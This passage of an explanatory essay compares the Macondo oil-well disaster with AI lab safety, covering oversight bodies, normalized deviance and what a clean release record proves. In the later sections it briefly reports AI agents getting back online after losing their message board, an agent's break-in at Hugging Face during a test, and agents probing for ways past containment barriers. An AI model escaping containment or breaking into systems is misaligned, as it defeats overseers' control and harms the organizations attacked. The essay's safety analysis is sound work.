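The US Navy divides these responsibilities within one organization. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office enforces the rules. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. As of 2011, it had not lost any that SUBSAFE had certified. A lab could similarly let people with no responsibility for release dates decide whether to accept a safety case. Unlike the Navy's technical authority, though, they would work for a company that has to compete.

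### Which combinations cover the gaps?

| Overseer | Free of gain? | Competent? | Controls late changes? | Can stop work? | Can compel and publish facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Only if the lab does not choose and pay it | Yes, with enough access | Can withdraw its approval | No | No |
| Permanent accident investigator | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the law allows |
| Industry body like INPO | No | Yes | Only if it inspects often | Only with help from a regulator or insurer | Gets facts from members but keeps them private |
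| Safety case | No, because the lab writes it | Depends on who reviews it | Yes, if each major change needs a new one | Only if someone outside can reject it | No, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check |

Safety cases and auditors work well together because a safety case requires the lab to say exactly why it believes a model is safe, and an auditor can then look for evidence against each claim. If the lab changes the model, both the safety case and the audit need updating. But a lab that doesn't need anyone's permission to continue can ignore the auditor.

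A regulator is the most obvious body to require that permission. At Peach Bottom, INPO supplied much of the expertise, and the federal regulator had the power to shut the plant. An AI regulator could use auditors in the same way if it kept enough experts of its own to recognize a bad audit.

Insurers and customers could also put pressure on labs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits for the AI they buy, settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and buy only from labs whose policies explicitly cover those risks. But a lab can turn down a government contract, and OpenAI has enough money to pay for all but the largest accidents itself. Neither kind of pressure is a good substitute for a legal power to stop a dangerous model.

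An accident investigator and an industry body would also complement each other. The investigator could compel a lab to explain a near miss, and the industry body could quickly warn every other lab. INPO posts lessons from its inspections on a private website and leaves out the plant's name to avoid embarrassing the company. The investigator could later publish a full report, because the public also needs to know how well the industry is policing itself.

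Adding more overseers helps less if they all depend on the same information. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the serious flaws in the evidence they see, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Now suppose the lab leaves the relevant evidence out in one case in ten. The reviewers would then miss:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.04) = 0.136, or about 14 percent

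A third, equally good reviewer would lower this only to about 11 percent, while giving the original two all the evidence would lower it to 4 percent. The power to compel disclosure could therefore help more than another audit.

Labs could give outsiders some of this access without waiting for Congress. A lab could guarantee its assessors several years of access, let them choose their own questions, and let them publish without its approval as long as they protected security secrets. METR would then have less reason to worry that a lab might deny it the next investigation because of a harsh report. A lab could still break the agreement or hide evidence, but it would find it harder to end a review just because it disliked the findings.

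## How far can one drilling accident tell us about AI?

The five tests come from findings about one accident in one industry. In 2026 two groups of researchers compared AI development with a wider range of disasters. They disagreed about which AI dangers deserve attention but found many of the same faults in the organizations that build AI.

### Two papers on past disasters

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, and engineers had documented the damage. But each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and come to see the practice as normal. NASA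 had earlier expected proof that flying was safe, but by the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather had to prove that it was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms in three disasters and then in AI development.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because it was faster and cheaper | People who argue for caution have to persuade those who argue for speed |
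| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning safely despite the eroded seals | Labs treat a release without incident as proof that their tests work |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps information from those who need it | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dealt with small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
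| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the government's aviation regulator | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Macondo shows signs of all four, but it only partly fits the idea of normalized deviance. The overdue recertification of the blowout preventer is the kind of lapse people get used to. Other decisions, such as using crack-plugging fluid as spacer, were too new for that.

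Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun" for AI, because the full evidence of this kind of drift appears only after a disaster. Safety researchers have left the labs, and the labs have rewritten their policies, but both could also happen in organizations that are learning. The paper suggests that a lab's policy changes should follow new safety information if it is learning and competitors' moves if it is drifting. By that standard, OpenAI's record is mixed, since its 2025 clause about rivals' releases was a response to competition and its stricter 2026 rules followed the Hugging Face break-in.

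The paper acknowledges other limits. An engineer can inspect a seal and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning sign. AI researchers also know much more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that risk arises when people, software and organizations interact in a particular setting. (AUC measures how accurately a model sorts things into categories.) They therefore reject talk of risk "from AI" in itself or from "hypothetical future inventions", and are more concerned with harms that have already happened. In one example, a health care model used past spending to estimate how sick patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated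 their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it.

Even so, Kroll and colleagues find familiar faults: organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, found in an internal test that rising interest rates could hurt it. Its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

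These authors admit that their list of faults is incomplete and that researchers have rarely checked whether popular remedies, such as documenting a model's data and limitations, make anyone safer. They favor a method called STAMP, in which analysts map who controls what in a system and look for ways an accident could happen. But they leave open whether it will work for AI, and warn that people may assume a system is safe because it passed such an analysis.

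The Hugging Face break-in supports part of their argument, because a flaw in another company's software, missing monitoring and a decision to let the test continue all contributed to it. But an AI agent that could break into a company by itself was hypothetical a few years ago, and a lab that prepared only for existing systems would have prepared too late. The organizational findings are useful either way, because a lab that suppresses bad news is badly placed to deal with any of these harms.

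The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely partly on the same sources and cases. Both draw on Vaughan, and both use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### A case chosen because it ended badly

Investigators examined Macondo and Challenger so thoroughly only because both ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues write that their cases show how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure". They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in every industry it covered, including oil and gas. This makes the pattern more credible, but if nearly every organization drifts this way and few have disasters, finding drift in a lab is only weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

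Suppose 10 percent of deepwater wells involved shortcuts like BP's. Even if the shortcuts made no difference, there would be a 10 percent chance that the one well to blow out was among them. If only 1 percent of wells involved such shortcuts, a coincidence would be much harder to believe. So how strongly the accident suggests that shortcuts contribute to blowouts depends on how common such shortcuts were. The Chief Counsel's team was investigating a single well and did not measure that.

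One of BP's choices, the long string of casing, can be compared with other companies' practice. The Wall Street Journal found that BP had used it on 35 percent of its deepwater Gulf wells since July 2003 and Anadarko, a partner in the Macondo well, on 42 percent, according to beSpacific's *WSJ Analysis*. The Daily Beast's *BP Used Riskier Well Design* (2010) gives the Journal's figures for Chevron (15 percent), Shell (8 percent) and BHP Billiton (4 percent). BP's own investigators reported that 57 percent of wells in the area around Macondo had long strings.

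These numbers show that the long string was common and usually ended well. But OE Digital's *Macondo the unfolding aftermath* objected to BP's use of its figure to defend the design, noting that people had also considered the Comet, an early jet airliner, safe until it failed. Anadarko said it did not use long strings in wells of the type BP was drilling, so its 42 percent figure may reveal little about what a careful company would have done at Macondo.

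Investigators could trace how one step led to the next, from the removal of the drilling mud to the flow of oil and gas past the failed cement. Tracing these steps can show how a decision became dangerous, but not how often such decisions end badly. Transocean's near miss in the North Sea also helps, because a crew there made similar mistakes but closed the well in time. Accounts of near misses are especially valuable for AI because they include cases that did not end in disaster.

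### Hindsight

People who know a well blew out tend to see recklessness in every decision that came before. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming operators acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. By that standard, some of the criticism of BP is unfair. For example, John Guide was reasonably worried about the extra centralizers, and BP's engineers had reasons besides cost for choosing the long string.

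Other criticisms don't depend on knowing the outcome. During the pressure test, the crew bled off far more fluid than a sound well would have released, and Mark Hafle questioned the result while there was still time to close the well. Hindsight is a bigger problem in the dispute over BP's motives, because investigators had to infer what people were thinking.

With AI, outsiders must judge the labs' decisions before knowing how they turn out. They may see a shorter test as efficient or reckless, depending on what they already believe about the lab. Both papers recommend a premortem, in which staff imagine a project has failed and work out why. This gives people permission to raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

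A lab could also decide in advance which test results would delay a release. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar practice at large technology companies, which set an "error budget", a limit on a service's downtime. If the service exceeds it, the company can delay new launches. Managers can often override the limit, but staff then have to review what happened. This works partly because downtime hurts the company's own business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

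### What a clean record proves

A long run of releases without a disaster may seem to answer worries about safety margins, but it proves surprisingly little. If each release has the same chance p of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent, the chance of n uneventful releases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that such a record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

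(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the approximation, called the rule of three, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. After 30 uneventful releases, a lab can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 3/30, or 10 percent, per release (9.5 percent by the exact formula). To rule out risks above 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 uneventful releases.

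The oil industry had a much longer record. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, told Congress in June 2010 that companies had successfully drilled 14,000 other deepwater wells around the world (Tillerson, 2010).

| Record without a disaster like Macondo | Number | Highest plausible risk each time |
|---|---|---|
| AI model releases (example) | 30 | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| ExxonMobil's deepwater wells in the Gulf | 35 | 8.6%, or 1 in 12 |
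| ExxonMobil's deepwater wells worldwide | 262 | 1.1%, or 1 in 87 |
| Other deepwater wells worldwide | 14,000 | 0.02%, or about 1 in 4,700 |

A record of 14,000 wells without a disaster was still consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 4,700 per well. Companies drilled 80 wells in at least 3,000 feet of water in the Gulf in 2009, according to Offshore's *GULF OF MEXICO*. At that pace, a risk of 1 in 4,700 would mean a disaster about every 58 years in the Gulf alone. Adding Macondo makes the record one disaster in 14,001 wells (n), which raises the highest plausible risk only to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 3,000. A single blowout is therefore weak evidence about the rate of blowouts, as was the earlier record without one.

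Tillerson used the 14,000 wells to argue that Macondo was a "dramatic departure from the industry norm". His company had an interest in that argument because it wanted to keep drilling in deep water. But in a speech published by BOEM, the head of the agency that replaced MMS said that government and industry had grown complacent over several decades and had not become more vigilant as drilling became more dangerous.

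The rule of three also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. Many of the 14,000 wells were presumably easier to drill than Macondo, so the bound for difficult wells was higher. The problem is worse for AI, because labs release new models largely because they can do more than the old ones. A model that cannot break into a well-protected network provides almost no evidence about one that can. If only a lab's last three releases resemble its next one, the exact formula gives:

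1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

The 63 percent figure is only an upper bound on the chance that the next release will cause a disaster, and other knowledge can justify a much lower estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. But doctors knew that the old dye caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. Assuming that the new dye was probably similar, Winkler and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 0.11 percent and a best estimate of 0.022 percent.

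Frontier AI has no old dye with a known rate of catastrophe, so people start from very different assumptions, and a short record cannot bring them together. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk per release is 5 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of 30 uneventful releases is about 21 percent in the first case and 97 percent in the second. After seeing them, that person should still give the higher risk a probability of:

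0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.97) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the upper bound as the real risk. The rule cannot show that the risk is anywhere near 10 percent, so it would be a misuse of the rule to multiply 10 percent by the $65 billion cost of Macondo and get an expected loss of $6.5 billion per release. That figure would justify 191 days of delay at $34 million a day if waiting removed the danger completely.

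Smaller incidents are a better source of numbers because they happen more often. Anthropic, for example, searched its test records and found enough attacks on real organizations to calculate a rough rate. But small accidents may have different causes from large ones, as BP's injury counts showed.

### Drillers knew how to check their work

Critics who said that BP should have done better could point to specific practices. Engineers rate how well casing is centered from 0 to 100 percent, and the industry's rule of thumb is 75 percent. While pumping cement, a crew can watch for a steady rise in pressure as the cement turns upward at the bottom of the well, and for a spike when the plug behind it lands. The American Petroleum Institute calls proper evaluation of the cement "indispensable", according to the National Commission's Chief Counsel.

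AI developers have no agreed measure of safety. Kroll and colleagues complain that labs treat good scores on standard tests as evidence of safety, when the scores describe a model and are a poor guide to what will happen when people use it. Barkett and colleagues note that when a model behaves safely in a test, testers cannot verify that it will do so elsewhere. Experts may therefore disagree about which checks are necessary, which makes it harder to accuse a lab of skipping one.

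Like AI testers, drillers could not directly see what they were testing, and each of their methods could miss a bad cement job. But engineers knew what their tests left out, such as the pressure at the bottom of the well, and could allow for it, whereas AI testers often don't know which conditions matter.

Some precautions in AI are also well understood. Engineers don't need a theory of safe AI to check that a test environment has no internet connection or to read alerts from monitoring software. The comparison with Macondo is strongest for failures to take precautions like these. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model that passed all its tests is safe to release.

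### What a well cannot do

AI agents can look for gaps in the barriers around them, whereas oil and gas under pressure simply escape through any gap they reach. OpenAI's agents did this when they replaced their lost message board and got back online. Adding a second barrier to a well helps as long as the same fault doesn't disable both. But a capable agent may search for a way past each barrier in turn, so a lab cannot estimate its safety by multiplying the chances that each barrier fails by accident.

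Wells are also separate, so a bad cement job at Macondo did not weaken the cement in other wells. But a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, and millions of people may be using the model when someone discovers the flaw. However, a lab that still controls its model can correct or withdraw every copy at once.

Stopping an AI system can be much faster than stopping a blowout. Engineers took almost three months to cap the Macondo well, while OpenAI says it can halt a training run's output in under a minute. But a lab can do this only while the model is running on computers the lab controls. It cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded, or take back instructions for making a weapon once the model has given them to someone.

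The Macondo blowout also did irreversible harm, since 11 men died, but the industry and the government survived it and could investigate what had gone wrong. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that people often adopt a precaution only after an accident. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it, either because society could not recover or because nobody could work out the cause.

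Experts disagree about how likely such a failure is, and a drilling accident cannot settle the question. If one is possible, though, regulators and labs would have to require some precautions before anyone could prove them necessary, and learn as much as they could from near misses, rather than wait to learn from an AI disaster like Macondo.
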